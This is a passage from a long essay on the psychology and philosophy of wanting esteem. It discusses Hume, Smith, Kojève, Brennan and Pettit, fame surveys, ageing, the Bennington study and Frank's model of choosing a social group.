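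Enemies provide another test. An enemy who respects Ruth is less likely to get in her way, so Cannell's theory implies that she should value his respect. Byrnes's theory implies that she should find an enemy's good feelings about her unpleasant. Yet people often seem to treasure a rival's grudging respect. Byrnes would probably say that people can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they are thinking about. A chess player who loathes her opponent might then enjoy his admiration while she thinks of him as someone who loves the game, and stop enjoying it when she remembers how he behaved at the last tournament.

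## Admired judges, strangers and posterity

The chess player who enjoys her rival's admiration while she thinks of him as someone who loves the game may want it for what it tells her. He knows good chess when he sees it, so if he admires her play, it is probably good. Many philosophers have thought that people want esteem mainly for this reason. Their argument is roughly:

1. People want esteem because it is evidence that they have merit.
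2. Praise is evidence of merit only if the person giving it can recognise merit and is responding to it.
3. So people get what they want from esteem only when it comes from competent and sincere judges.

If the argument is sound, it supports and explains the admired-judge reading. Ruth wants the good opinion of the two seniors who catch everybody else's mistakes because, if they find none in her work, it probably has none.

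### Deserved and undeserved praise

David Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), observed that people enjoy the approval of those they esteem much more than the approval of those they despise. He thought praise pleases us by bringing us to share the good opinion. Another person's judgement is a kind of argument that we have the quality he praises, and we also catch his feelings about us, much as we catch a cheerful mood from company. Praise that can't bring us to share the opinion gives little pleasure, so a soldier who knows he is no speaker doesn't care for praise of his eloquence, even from the whole world.

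Hume concluded that people have no inborn desire for fame. If they had one, he argued, every favourable opinion would please them equally, because a fool's opinion and a wise man's are both the opinions of other people. But an inborn drive can be selective. Hunger is inborn, and hungry people don't want to eat grass. The inborn circuit that Byrnes proposes also responds to some people much more than to others.

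Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), accepted that people are born wanting approval, which he thought nature had made agreeable "for its own sake". But he thought people also want to deserve approval, whether or not anyone gives it, and that this second desire is stronger in "every well-formed mind". He argued that someone who praises us for something we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person", so the praise ought to embarrass us.

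Smith also predicted that if people use others' opinions to settle doubts about themselves, they should care most about those opinions when they are least certain. He thought poets and mathematicians confirmed this. Poets can hardly ever be sure that their verses are good, and Racine gave up writing for the stage after the cool reception of *Phèdre*. Mathematicians can check their proofs, and two eminent ones he knew, Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, never seemed uneasy when the public neglected their work. Smith supposed that Isaac Newton had been equally calm.

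Smith was wrong about Newton, who threatened to withhold the third book of the *Principia* when Robert Hooke claimed some of the credit for the law of gravitation in 1686. Newton had no doubt that his mathematics was right, so he can't have wanted Hooke's acknowledgement as evidence of that. The poets' reactions to criticism are also hard for Smith to explain if only competent judges matter. Racine told his son that the most paltry criticism had always hurt him more than the highest praise had pleased him, and Pope wrote a long satire against critics whom Smith considered contemptible.

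Plagiarists are the obvious counterexample to the first premise, because they enjoy praise they know belongs to somebody else. Hume called this "castle-building", in which the imagination enjoys a fiction that feels more solid because other people believe it. Smith thought it was the vanity of a weak man, who sees himself as his deceived admirers do and forgets what he knows. Both explanations may be right about some plagiarists. But a man can remember that he copied a poem and still like being the person everyone at dinner wants to sit beside, which suggests he wants admiration for itself.

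Smith came close to conceding this. A man who went to court only to find out whether he was in the right would never bribe the judges, because he would learn nothing from a verdict he had paid for. Likewise, people who wanted praise only as proof of merit would never try to get it unfairly, but Smith admitted that even very able people do. Racine himself helped lead a literary faction that disparaged its rivals, and in England Joseph Addison led one against Pope.

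Undeserved blame causes a similar problem. Smith describes Jean Calas, whom a court in Toulouse sent to a horrible death in 1762 for murdering his son. Calas was innocent, and when a monk urged him to confess, he asked whether the monk could believe him guilty. Calas knew he hadn't killed anyone, so the verdict was no evidence to him of what he had done. Smith suggests that false accusations hurt partly because pain is stronger than pleasure, and partly because nobody knows quite what he is capable of, so his friends' distrust adds to a doubt he already has. The second suggestion keeps some role for evidence, but it hardly fits Calas, who seems simply to have minded what people thought of him.

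The first premise is therefore only partly true. People use esteem as evidence, and they seem to want it more when they are unsure of themselves, but they also want it when they can't learn anything from it.

### Who certifies the judges

The second premise leads to a regress. Ruth trusts her seniors' praise because she thinks they are good judges of laboratory work. But if she can't tell whether her own work is good, how can she tell whether they are good at judging it? She could rely on the director, who thinks highly of them, but then she would need a reason to trust the director.

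In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (2004), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit say that an audience's quality depends partly on how much esteem its members themselves have in the field. This reasonably describes how people choose judges, but it doesn't stop the regress, because the members' esteem depends in turn on the quality of another audience.

In Ruth's case, evidence rather than opinion can stop it. When her seniors say a result is wrong, somebody can repeat the test, and Ruth may have seen them proved right forty times. It can be easier to check a judge than to do what the judge does. For example, a man who can't cook can still find out which restaurant guide's recommendations regularly get him a good dinner.

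Poetry has no equivalent of the repeated test, so poets' reputations may rest only on one another's judgment. Three poets who praise only one another can each truthfully say that highly esteemed poets admire them. Each has the esteem of judges he respects, but none has learned whether he can write well. The admired-judge reading can therefore correctly describe what someone wants even if the esteem she gets is poor evidence of her ability. To predict whose praise she will seek, we have to know whom she respects, even if her respect is mistaken.

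Hume noticed that whose opinion matters to us also depends on kinship and proximity, which have little to do with competence. Men of good family who had lost their money often left home to do menial work among strangers. Their distant relatives still despised them, and so did their new neighbours, who were not related to them. Hume thought that contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both related to us and close by, so separating the two made it easier to bear. The man's leaving did not make his relatives worse judges. Hume's story is only an observation, but it suggests that an old group's opinion loses much of its force with distance and keeps some of it, as if *a*, the constant for original attachment, were small but above zero.

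### The master and the servant

G. W. F. Hegel gave a different reason why some people's esteem fails to satisfy. In a passage of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people meet, and each wants the other to recognise him as a free and independent being. They fight, each to show that he values this recognition more than his life. One gives in because he is afraid to die, and becomes the other's servant. The master now has the servant's recognition, but it is worth little to him because he thinks of the servant as hardly more than a tool.

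Alexandre Kojève, whose lectures in Paris in the 1930s made the passage famous, concluded that the master is at an impasse. The master risked his life to be recognised by an equal, but by winning he turned that equal into a servant, whose recognition can't satisfy him. The argument assumes that a person wants recognition, that only someone he recognises in return can provide it, and that the master doesn't recognise the servant.

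Kojève's argument differs from Smith's because the judge's competence plays no part in it. Suppose a Roman landowner who writes verse owns a Greek secretary, the best critic in the city. The secretary praises the verses, but he has good reason to flatter his owner. Then the landowner overhears him praising them to a friend, when he has no reason to lie. The landowner now has excellent evidence that he writes well, which is what Smith thinks he should want from praise. If Kojève is right, the landowner is still unsatisfied, because the praise comes from a man he regards as property.

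He might well be delighted by the secretary's praise, and a reader who agrees has reason to doubt the second assumption. One could reply that his delight shows that he is treating the secretary as a fellow man of letters, at least for the evening. But if being pleased by someone's praise is enough to show that one recognises him, no example could count against Kojève.

The impasse also depends on the story having only two people. Real slave-owners lived among other slave-owners, who could give them the recognition they refused to accept from their slaves. Kojève's argument may explain why a servant's praise can fail to satisfy a master, but it doesn't follow that masters as a class went without esteem. The argument applies best to an absolute ruler, who has no equals.

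### Hired applause

A ruler can pay people to clap, but according to Brennan and Pettit's *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), nobody can buy another person's good opinion or sell his own. Brennan and Pettit explain in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000) that an evaluation is an involuntary response to how something seems. A critic can choose whether to read a novel, but he can't choose to admire it. If he offers to admire it for a fee, he can deliver only kind words, and he can't supply anyone else's admiration either.

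He can, however, sell three services that tend to produce esteem. He can pay attention to the author's best work and ignore the poems she published at nineteen, speak well of her to others, and let people see them together, so that his standing raises hers. But if everyone knows she is paying him, nobody will believe his praise. Brennan and Pettit think that people therefore usually exchange these services without bargaining. The critic praises friends whose work he admires and never thinks about what he gets in return. But if they lost interest in his books, he would probably drift towards other friends.

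Some people buy applause all the same. The Roman biographer Suetonius reports that the emperor Nero had more than five thousand young men trained in several styles of clapping for his singing, and paid their leaders 400,000 sesterces each. Nero can't have taken their applause as evidence that he sang well. He may just have liked being applauded, or he may have hoped that the rest of the audience would join in.

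We can separate these motives by imagining a soprano who pays fifty strangers to clap in an otherwise empty hall. There is nobody else to influence, and she learns nothing about her singing. Someone who wanted esteem only as evidence wouldn't pay for this. The men who gave up part of their chance of winning $20 in exchange for prompted applause were in a similar position, though the players who congratulated them may have been partly sincere.

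Now suppose her brother hires the fifty strangers without telling her. She has a wonderful evening, finds out a year later, and is mortified. She must have wanted the strangers to admire her, not merely to hear clapping. She might have wanted their admiration for itself, or as evidence that she sings well. To tell which, suppose she learns instead that the fifty were unpaid and all loved her singing, but were tone-deaf. If she is just as mortified, she wanted evidence, but if she laughs and still remembers the evening fondly, she wanted the admiration itself.

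Praise can still be worth having when the person praised has paid the judge. If the soprano pays a great teacher to listen to her for an hour and say honestly what he thinks, she can value his praise because he was free to criticize her. Similarly, candidates pay to take music examinations and are proud of passing them.

### Trying to impress

Buying praise shows that one wants it, and showing this can itself lower other people's opinion of the buyer. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". Boethius, a Roman statesman of the sixth century, tells of a man who insulted a self-proclaimed philosopher to test him. The would-be philosopher bore the insults patiently, then asked, "Now do you see that I am a philosopher?" The man replied that he would have if the other had kept quiet.

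Brennan and Pettit think Elster exaggerates. A pianist who is plainly showing off may seem immodest, but she is still playing the notes, so the audience has just as much evidence of her skill. Showing off does weaken evidence of kindness, though. If a man gives to charity because people are watching, they can't infer that he would give when alone.

*Be careful what you wish for* reports, from five pre-registered studies, that people gave less status to co-workers who seemed to want it badly. The result was the same when the researchers varied how much a person appeared to want status, so the appearance of wanting it was the cause. Participants thought people who seemed eager for status were selfish, and penalized them less if they also seemed concerned for others.

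In their 2004 article, Brennan and Pettit give a simple model of how public a person should want a good deed to be. Let *P* be the probability that others will see it. Those who do see it will feel esteem *E*, which falls as *P* rises, because a deed in full view might be a performance:

*E* = *A* − (*A* − *B*) × *P*

Here *A* is the esteem for a deed that hardly anyone was likely to see, and *B* is the esteem for one that others were certain to see. Expected esteem is *P* × *E*, the chance of being seen multiplied by the esteem felt by those who see the deed. Suppose that *A* is 10 and *B* is 2 for an act of charity. Giving in full view brings 2 units of esteem. Expected esteem is highest, at about 3.1 units, when the chance of being seen is 0.625 and those who see the act feel 5 units. If *A* is 10 and *B* is 9 for a piano recital, the pianist does best to play in front of everybody. In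 general, some privacy increases expected esteem only when *B* is less than half of *A*.

The model describes someone who wants as much esteem as possible and doesn't care whether she deserves it. She is hard to tell apart from Smith's wise man, who does good without seeking praise, because both avoid an audience when giving to charity.

### Whether fame is a separate desire

The admired-judge reading does not easily explain the appeal of fame, because most of a famous person's admirers are strangers whose judgement she knows nothing about. Hume thought a man could enjoy popular fame even while despising the public, because its numbers give it "additional weight and authority".

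A singer could reasonably trust a large crowd of mediocre judges over one good critic. If each of 101 listeners independently has a 55% chance of judging a song correctly, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 listeners, it will be right about 99.9% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. But real audiences copy one another, and a thousand people who follow one reviewer provide no more evidence than the reviewer alone. And if listeners are right less than half the time, the majority of a bigger crowd is more likely to be wrong.

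Perhaps people want fame only to impress those they already know. A singer may picture her old schoolmates seeing her on television, and care about three million other viewers only because her schoolmates notice people whom millions watch. Pseudonyms could provide a test. A judge might write crime novels under another name and be admired by millions of readers, while nobody she knows realizes that she is the author. If she wanted fame only to impress her friends and colleagues, this fame would be useless to her, and she would be better off if they wrongly believed that she had written somebody else's bestsellers.

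Real pseudonyms rarely separate the two motives so cleanly because, as Brennan and Pettit point out, an editor, an agent and a few friends usually know the secret. Writers also hide their names for other reasons. Walter Scott, already a well-known poet, published his first novel anonymously, so its failure would not have hurt his reputation. George Eliot was living with a married man, and her pseudonym could keep readers from judging her novels by her private life.

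Keeping reputations apart has a price. Brennan and Pettit assume that good reputations strengthen each other, so that a person's total reputation is

*R*(1) + *R*(2) + *c* × *R*(1) × *R*(2)

where *c* is a positive constant. If the judge's reputation is 5 among lawyers and 4 as a novelist, and *c* is 0.1, she has 9 units while her names are separate and would have 11 if she revealed that she was both. On these figures, she has a reason to want her colleagues to know about the novels even if she also wants fame among strangers.

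From the 1930s, a group of French mathematicians published important work as "Nicolas Bourbaki", and each gave up the public credit he might have had. Brennan and Pettit suggest that by keeping such a secret, members show one another that only the group's esteem counts, which is flattering when it comes from people one admires. If that was their motive, the Bourbaki mathematicians preferred the esteem of a few excellent judges to that of a large public, as the admired-judge reading predicts.

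### Surveys of the wish for fame

Psychologists have mostly studied fame by asking people what attracts them to it. In *Fame and the social self*, Greenwood, Long and Dal Cin (2013) surveyed 371 American adults online, aged 18 to 73, about how appealing they found 18 aspects of being famous. Their answers fell into three groups. "Visibility" included being recognised by strangers in public and appearing on a magazine cover. "Status" was mostly about luxury, such as living in a mansion, so it is closer to wealth than to respect and deference. "Prosocial" appeal included supporting good causes and making family and friends proud.

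The researchers compared these ratings with how much each participant worried about being accepted ("need to belong"), how connected they felt to the people around them ("relatedness"), and how narcissistic they said they were. The table gives the correlations, controlling for age and gender.

| | Visibility | Status | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need to belong | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Narcissism | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
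| Relatedness | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The desire for fame seems to include at least two wishes, one of which is for the attention of strangers. The appeal of visibility and the prosocial appeal of fame were correlated at 0.42, but people who felt well connected were more drawn to the prosocial side and no more drawn to visibility. If people wanted strangers to recognise them only to impress family and friends, the two appeals should be closely correlated.

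The attention that fame brings doesn't seem to be a simple replacement for missing friends, because people who felt poorly connected did not find visibility more appealing. People who worried about acceptance did, and Greenwood and colleagues suggest that imagining fame may soothe this worry. People with this worry may see fame as acceptance on a very large scale.

These correlations are weak. Age, gender and the three traits together explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in how appealing participants found each aspect of fame. The survey also measured fame's appeal, not what people would give up for it. On average, participants said they rarely imagined being famous and thought it very unlikely to happen to them.

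*Connecting the dots between narcissism and fame appeal* (Greenwood, 2025) describes a later survey of 355 students that separated grandiose narcissists, who feel superior, from vulnerable ones, who are easily hurt. Both kinds were drawn to visibility, and a statistical analysis suggests this was partly because they more often imagined an audience noticing and admiring them. But the students answered everything in one survey, so it could equally be that wanting fame makes people imagine an audience.

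*Grandiose narcissists seek status selectively* (2018) reports that highly narcissistic people most wanted to be like social media users who had succeeded in becoming famous. They disliked users who had tried and failed more than those who had never tried. They wanted to be like a celebrity only if they felt similar to that person. Highly narcissistic people may therefore want fame mainly when they think they can get it, as Priya might choose the maths prize partly because she expects to win it.

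None of these surveys asked participants whether they respected the strangers' judgement or whom they pictured in the crowd. Either question would distinguish the interpretations better than another measure of narcissism.

### People not yet born

Fame after death can't bring a person money or invitations, or reassure her of her merit. Yet Smith noted that men have thrown away their lives for it, and he thought they enjoyed it beforehand in imagination. Thinking about death may strengthen the desire for fame. Greenwood and colleagues describe experiments by Greenberg and colleagues in which people reminded of death became more interested in being famous and in having a star named after them.

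Ancient writers tried to argue people out of wanting fame among strangers and posterity. In Cicero's *Dream of Scipio*, written in the 50s BC, a Roman general dreams that his dead grandfather shows him the earth from the heavens, tiny and inhabited only in scattered patches. The grandfather tells him that no Roman's name will cross the Ganges, that floods and fires will destroy the memory of those who do become known, and that people born earlier, who were just as numerous and certainly better, never spoke of him.

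Boethius took up the argument in the second book of *The Consolation of Philosophy*, which he wrote in about 524 while in prison awaiting execution. He added that nations disagree about what deserves praise, so what makes a man famous in one country may disgrace him in another. He also argued that even ten thousand years of fame are nothing beside eternity, since a finite number has no proportion to an infinite one.

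These arguments defeat the wish for universal or everlasting fame, but few people need that much. Ruth is content with her two seniors, though they are also a tiny audience on a tiny planet. If an audience had to be large on a cosmic scale, no one's esteem would be worth having, and neither would ordinary pleasures such as dinner.

Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, had a better argument. He says in his *Meditations* that the people of the future will be exactly like the people one can't stand now, and will die just as soon. He finds it odd that men refuse to praise their contemporaries yet long for praise from people they will never see, and compares this to being upset that one's ancestors didn't praise one. His argument weakens the wish for posthumous fame if someone wants it from good judges, because if he is right, posterity will judge no better than the living.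 He may be too pessimistic about fields that make progress, since later mathematicians can tell better than a man's contemporaries whether his strange new proof was sound.

Cicero wasn't persuaded by his own case against fame. In 55 BC he asked the historian Lucceius to write an account of his year as consul, and to praise it more warmly than Lucceius perhaps felt, so that Cicero could enjoy a little glory while he was still alive. He had also remarked in a speech that philosophers put their names on the books in which they tell people to despise fame.

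A desire for the esteem of people not yet born is hard to fit into the fixed-group reading. A person can't have first attached himself to people who didn't exist, and he can't want the esteem of those particular people because he can't pick them out. He can only want it from whoever fits some description. The reading can still account for this desire if the group is an institution, such as Rome or a college. The current-group reading also has to define the group more broadly. A physicist could count physicists of the year 2300 as part of her group, but then her group is no longer just the people she works with.

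The admired-judge reading explains the desire for posthumous esteem better, since a person can respect future judges if she expects them to know more. But the argument that people want esteem as evidence is weakest here, because she can't learn anything from praise that arrives after her death. At most, she can want to deserve it. Smith saw little difference between praise that will come when we can't enjoy it and praise that would come if people knew the facts, and anyone who can care about the first can also care about the second.

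William James wrote in the *Principles* that a man who defies his family and his club for the sake of conscience draws strength from the thought of better possible judges. He may not expect their approval in his lifetime, and may even expect that the later generations who would approve of him will never hear his name. James thought that as people improve, they replace lower tribunals with higher ones, and that the highest is an ideal judge, whom he identified with God.

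For a believer, God is a real audience, but for anyone else the ideal judge is only a description of someone who would see everything and judge it rightly. Wanting that judge's approval is hard to distinguish from wanting to be good. The idea is also easy to misuse, because a man whom everyone finds boring can decide that an ideal judge would find him fascinating, and so imagine a judge who is easily pleased. One way to tell whether he respects his imagined judge is to ask him when it last disapproved of something he wanted to do.

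## How the valued audience changes over a lifetime

Suppose Ruth retires from the laboratory at sixty-five, and at seventy she turns down an invitation to address her old profession and spends the day with her sister instead. She may care less about anyone's esteem than she used to, or she may want it as much as ever, but from her sister rather than from other scientists. Her choice may also reflect a change in the company she lives among, if she moved to her sister's village for the sea air and now has nobody else nearby to impress.

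### How strongly people want to be admired

LaFontana and Cillessen (2010) gave 1,013 pupils and students, aged 6 to 22, dilemmas in which they had to choose between becoming more popular and friendship, personal achievement, obeying rules, helping others or romance. Early adolescents gave popularity a higher priority than younger or older participants did. Boys cared more about popularity than girls did, and students from the majority group cared more than those from minorities.

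The dilemmas measured how much people valued popularity relative to other things. A sixteen-year-old may choose popularity less often than a thirteen-year-old because she has fallen in love, even if she wants popularity just as much. Popularity is also only one kind of esteem. A nineteen-year-old who doesn't mind being unpopular may badly want her tutor to think her clever, so part of the decline could be because people want esteem from a different audience.

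Ha, Mayeux and colleagues (2013) studied 288 Dutch fourteen-year-olds and found that the priority the teenagers gave to popularity was distinct from how popular they were (*Aggressive effects of prioritizing popularity in early adolescence*).

The European Social Survey asks adults how much they resemble someone who likes to show his abilities and wants others to admire what he does. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who devised the questions, found that older people generally consider this kind of success less important than younger people do.

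It is tempting to conclude that the wish for admiration fades with age, but a survey that questions everybody in the same year can't show this, because

age = year of the survey − year of birth

A single survey can't show whether people care less about esteem as they age or whether generations differ. Suppose that in 2010 people aged 20 rate the importance of being admired at 7 out of 10, and people aged 70 rate it at 4. Everyone may lose 3 points over fifty years. Or people born in 1940 may have given it a 4 all their lives, because their parents thought showing off was vulgar, and people born in 1990 may still give it a 7 in 2060. Following the same people for decades rules out differences between generations, but a war or a recession during those decades could also change everyone's answers.

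LaFontana and Cillessen's study was also cross-sectional, meaning it compared people of different ages at one time. Age is a likelier explanation for its results than generation, since its youngest and oldest participants were born only about sixteen years apart, and priorities would have had to rise and fall again within that time. But its oldest participants were all at college, and people who go to college may already have cared more about achievement at thirteen than those who don't, which would exaggerate the fall.

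People of the same age also differ in how strongly they react to others' opinions. To find out why, Klippel, Reininghaus and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity to Peer Evaluation and Its Genetic and Environmental Determinants*, studied 354 pairs of Belgian twins with an average age of about 18. Each twin made a short video and a written profile, and about two weeks later received ratings from five fictitious peers. A bar chart showed the twin scoring about halfway up on intelligence, appearance and likeability, while the average person supposedly scored about 80%. Eight of the fifteen accompanying comments were mildly unkind, such as "strange nose". The researchers measured the twins' mood before and after, and also how quickly they paired words about themselves with pleasant words, an indirect test of self-esteem.

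If genes explain why some people react more strongly than others, identical twins should react more alike than fraternal twins. The usual estimate of the share of the differences that genes explain is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

For the change in self-esteem, this is 2 × (0.138 − 0.118) = 0.04, or 4%. It is 17% for the increase in bad feelings and zero for the loss of good ones, and none of these figures is distinguishable from zero. Most of the variation came from the non-shared environment, which is whatever makes twins from the same home different.

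Measurement errors also fall into that category, and they may be large, because even identical twins' reactions hardly matched. With only 128 identical pairs, a true heritability of 40% could have produced these results. The study is therefore weak evidence against Byrnes's view that genes partly determine how much someone cares about status. It is no evidence against an inborn drive that everybody has equally, since heritability concerns only differences between people.

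Twins who placed themselves lower in the community that mattered most to them lost more self-esteem after the ratings. Bad feelings rose more in those who remembered worse bullying, though this link is borderline. How often they had been bullied made no clear difference, so perhaps sensitive people remember the same teasing as worse. Klippel and colleagues had no older group, so they couldn't test whether these reactions weaken later in life.

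### From parents to classmates

In the usual account of adolescence, friends replace parents as the people whose opinion counts. The psychologist Thomas Berndt (1979) found some support for this. He gave American pupils, aged about eight to eighteen, imaginary situations in which parents or friends urged them to do something. Older pupils were less willing to go along with their parents. Willingness to join friends in misbehaviour peaked at around fourteen or fifteen and then declined. However, the study was cross-sectional, and a child may obey her parents to avoid punishment rather than to win their esteem.

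But the audience may depend on the subject. Clay Brittain (1963) gave high-school girls stories in which a girl's parents recommended one course and her friends another. Later the girls read the stories again with the advice swapped, so Brittain could see who had influenced each answer. They tended to side with friends about what to wear, and with parents about matters such as which part-time job to take. *Reference Groups* says a person may give each of several groups a "limited jurisdiction", so a girl who changes her clothes to please her friends may still care what her father thinks of her.

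School also contains more than one audience. Sweeting and Hunt (2014), in *Adolescent socio-economic and school-based social status, health and well-being*, asked 2,503 Scottish pupils aged 13 to 15 to compare themselves with others in their year on seven ladders: popular, powerful, respected, attractive or stylish, sporty, a trouble-maker and good at schoolwork. Pupils who rated themselves as popular and powerful also tended to rate themselves as trouble-makers, while those who said they did well at school tended not to. So a pupil may find it hard to win the esteem of her classmates and her teachers at the same time, as Priya did with the guitar and the maths prize.

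The pupils also rated their family's place in Scottish society. Their health and wellbeing were more closely related to their standing at school than to this rating or their family's actual affluence. For example, compared with pupils who placed themselves high in schoolwork, those who placed themselves low had 1.9 times the odds of reporting many physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach aches. The figure was 1.4 for pupils who placed their family low in society.

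Popular pupils were less distressed than pupils with low standing among their peers, but angrier. In an earlier study that used the same ladders, fifteen-year-olds with high standing in schoolwork or sport had less cortisol, a stress hormone, whereas those with high standing among their peers had more. This may be because popular pupils have to work to stay popular.

These findings fit the idea that classmates are an important audience at fourteen. But unhappy pupils may underrate themselves, and Sweeting and Hunt had the full set of measures for only one year. The pattern was also different among 15- to 17-year-olds in Central and Eastern Europe, whose self-rated health was more closely related to their family's place in society than to their own standing at school.

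### Fewer people, better known

Older people usually see fewer acquaintances but keep their close friends and relatives. The psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory explains this by how much time people think they have left. According to the theory, people who expect a long future look for information and new contacts that may be useful later, while people who expect little time care more about how an encounter feels now and prefer people they already love. Age matters in this theory mainly because older people have less time left.

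Fredrickson and Carstensen (1990) asked people whether they would rather spend a free half hour with a member of their immediate family, a recent acquaintance with whom they had a lot in common, or the author of a book they had just read. Older people mostly chose the relative, and younger people had no such clear preference. But when younger people imagined that they were about to move across the country alone, they too favoured the relative.

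Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz (1999) then asked people to imagine that a medical advance would give them twenty more years of good health than they had expected. Older people's preference for relatives largely disappeared. The researchers also surveyed people in Hong Kong around its return to China in 1997, which many residents saw as the end of an era. Shortly before the handover, young people preferred familiar company as much as old people did, but the age difference returned afterwards.

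If a survey found only that old people are closer to their families, their generation's upbringing could explain the result. Asking people to imagine different futures avoids this problem, because it changed the choices of people of the same generation. Carstensen and Fredrickson (1998) also studied gay men of similar ages, some of whom had HIV, at a time when its symptoms usually meant an early death. Much like old people, the men with symptoms gave more weight to how they would feel with a possible companion.

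These studies measured whose company people wanted, not whose admiration. The two can differ, as when Ruth misses her old netball team. To test whether the audience for esteem also narrows, researchers would have to offer people praise from a relative, an acquaintance and an author, and see whose praise they would give something up to get.

Even if the audience she values does narrow, her preferences may not have changed. Suppose that half an hour with an interesting stranger is worth 2 units of enjoyment now, plus 1 for each year in which the acquaintance may lead to something, and that half an hour with a sister is worth 8. With twenty years ahead, the stranger is worth 22, and with three years, only 5. A person with these tastes all her life would switch to her sister once she had fewer than six years left. Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes stayed the same and she had less to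 gain from the stranger. Carstensen thinks people's goals change, and a choice of companion can't distinguish the two explanations. None of the three readings predicts the switch by itself, since the sister was always family and needn't have become a better judge of anything.

### The Bennington women

The best-known study of a change of audience began at Bennington, a new, experimental women's college in Vermont, where the psychologist Theodore Newcomb joined the staff in 1934. Most of the students came from rich, conservative families, but most of their teachers were not conservative. Newcomb measured the students' political attitudes repeatedly while they were there and interviewed them about how they saw the college.

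The students' views moved steadily to the left. In the presidential election of 1936, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 43% of second-years and 15% of those in their third and fourth years. The national mood during the Depression can't easily explain this gap, because students in every year lived through the same election. Conservative students might have been more likely to leave, but Newcomb didn't think enough of them had left to account for the gap.

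The political scientist Philip Converse recounts in his memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb* that the change was greatest among the students who were most involved in college life and most respected by the others. Liberal students were also more likely to be leaders, and students tended to count more liberal classmates among their closer friends. So being liberal helped a student win her classmates' esteem. One student told Newcomb that she had become liberal for the prestige at first, but had stayed liberal because she now thought the problems were important. If she was right about herself, her views no longer depended on her wish for esteem.

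Not every student adopted the college as a new audience. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991), by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb, found that about 60% of students from conservative families remained Republican, while about 90% of those from liberal families remained liberal. Some of the conservative students knew what the college admired but cared more about what their parents would think.

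Newcomb found the women again in about 1960, when they were middle-aged. Their politics had changed remarkably little, and Converse says this was equally true of women who had become liberal at the college and those who had arrived liberal. In the 1980s, when the women were around seventy, Newcomb and Alwin began another round. According to the grant application reproduced on Grantome, they planned to interview about 400 of the women by telephone and compare their answers with those from the 1930s and 1960s. In the 1984 election the women favoured the Democrat by about three to one, while other college-educated women of their age favoured the Republican by about the same margin.

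Newcomb and his colleagues followed the same people for half a century, so these are not differences between generations. But all of the women belonged to the generation that came of age during the Depression, and students who entered a similar college in 1955 might have drifted back.

A defender of the fixed-group reading could say that the women still wanted their college friends' good opinion. *Reference Groups* allows for this, since people keep some old groups in mind long after leaving them, though they may also stop thinking about a recent group when they adopt a new one. A woman voting in 1984 might have imagined what her 1937 room-mate would think. But people can keep a belief without seeking anyone's approval, so she may have kept her politics without caring whether anyone from college would be pleased.

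In a 1963 paper, Newcomb argued that the Bennington women had largely stayed liberal because they had found husbands and friends who supported their views. If so, their attitudes lasted even though their reference group changed. At forty, a woman might win her husband's approval for the same opinions her classmates had once approved of.

The psychologist David Sears pointed out that a political attitude may stay the same because it resists pressure or because it faces none, so its stability doesn't reveal its strength. A liberal woman with a liberal husband and liberal neighbours hardly ever had to choose between her old classmates' opinion and her present friends'. Women who married conservatives or moved to conservative towns would be more informative. If they kept their politics and still enjoyed imagining what their old classmates would say, that would support the fixed-group reading,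 but if they had forgotten their classmates, only their political beliefs would have lasted.

Attitudes are also fairly stable in people who never went to a college like Bennington. Sears and Carolyn Funk (1999) analyzed the party loyalties and ideology of 1,272 unusually intelligent Americans from about age thirty to retirement. The participants' positions in 1940 and 1977 correlated at about 0.65. So only the Bennington women's change during college needs a special explanation, not their consistency afterward.

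Continued contact may affect what people do more than what they believe. In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), the sociologist Doug McAdam traced 330 people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, including 212 who took part and 118 who withdrew. The two groups had looked similar on their applications, but those who took part were still more politically active many years later. The most active were those who had stayed in touch with other volunteers. Perhaps they wanted their old comrades to keep admiring them, but committed activists would also have had more reason to stay in touch.

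### Choosing a pond

People choose many of their audiences, as most of the Bennington women chose their husbands and friends. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), the economist Robert Frank treated the choice of a group as a purchase. He assumed that people care about their rank among those they see every day, and that nobody has to stay in a group where she is at the bottom. A group can therefore have contented members at the top only if it gives those at the bottom a reason to stay.

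Suppose Alma's work is worth $50 an hour to a laboratory and Bea's is worth $40. Each could work among equals and earn that amount. But Alma would give up as much as $6 an hour to be the best in the room, and Bea would accept being the worst for an extra $3. If they work together and $4 an hour of what Alma produces goes to Bea, Alma earns $46 and Bea $44. Both are better off, because Alma gives up $4 for a rank worth $6 to her and Bea receives $4 for a rank she would have accepted for $3. Their pay differs by only $2, although their output differs by $10.

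The bargain works only because Alma cares more about rank than Bea does. If both valued rank at $5, neither could gain from the bargain, and they might as well work among equals. People who care a lot about local rank should therefore accept lower pay to be near the top of a weaker firm, while people who care little should take higher pay and a low rank in a stronger one. Similarly, a scholar might give up the prestige of a famous university, where she is one of the weaker members of her department, to work at an obscure one where everybody consults her.

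Frank pointed out that pay within firms varies much less than workers' output. He expected the difference to be greatest where colleagues spend the most time together, and compared several occupations. Estate agents, who work mostly alone, kept a large share of any extra money they brought in. Car salespeople, who share a showroom, kept less, and university chemists, who may share a laboratory for years, kept the least. This order matches his prediction, but the jobs also differ in other ways. A house sale is easier to value than a chemist's experiment, and an employer may avoid large pay differences because they discourage people from helping each other.

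If Frank is right, the group someone chooses shows how strongly they want rank. That would also count against the admired-judge reading. Under that reading, Alma should prefer the laboratory with the best scientists, even if she was the worst of them, because their occasional praise would mean more. But Frank is writing about rank, and Bea may only be someone Alma compares herself with, not someone whose esteem she wants.

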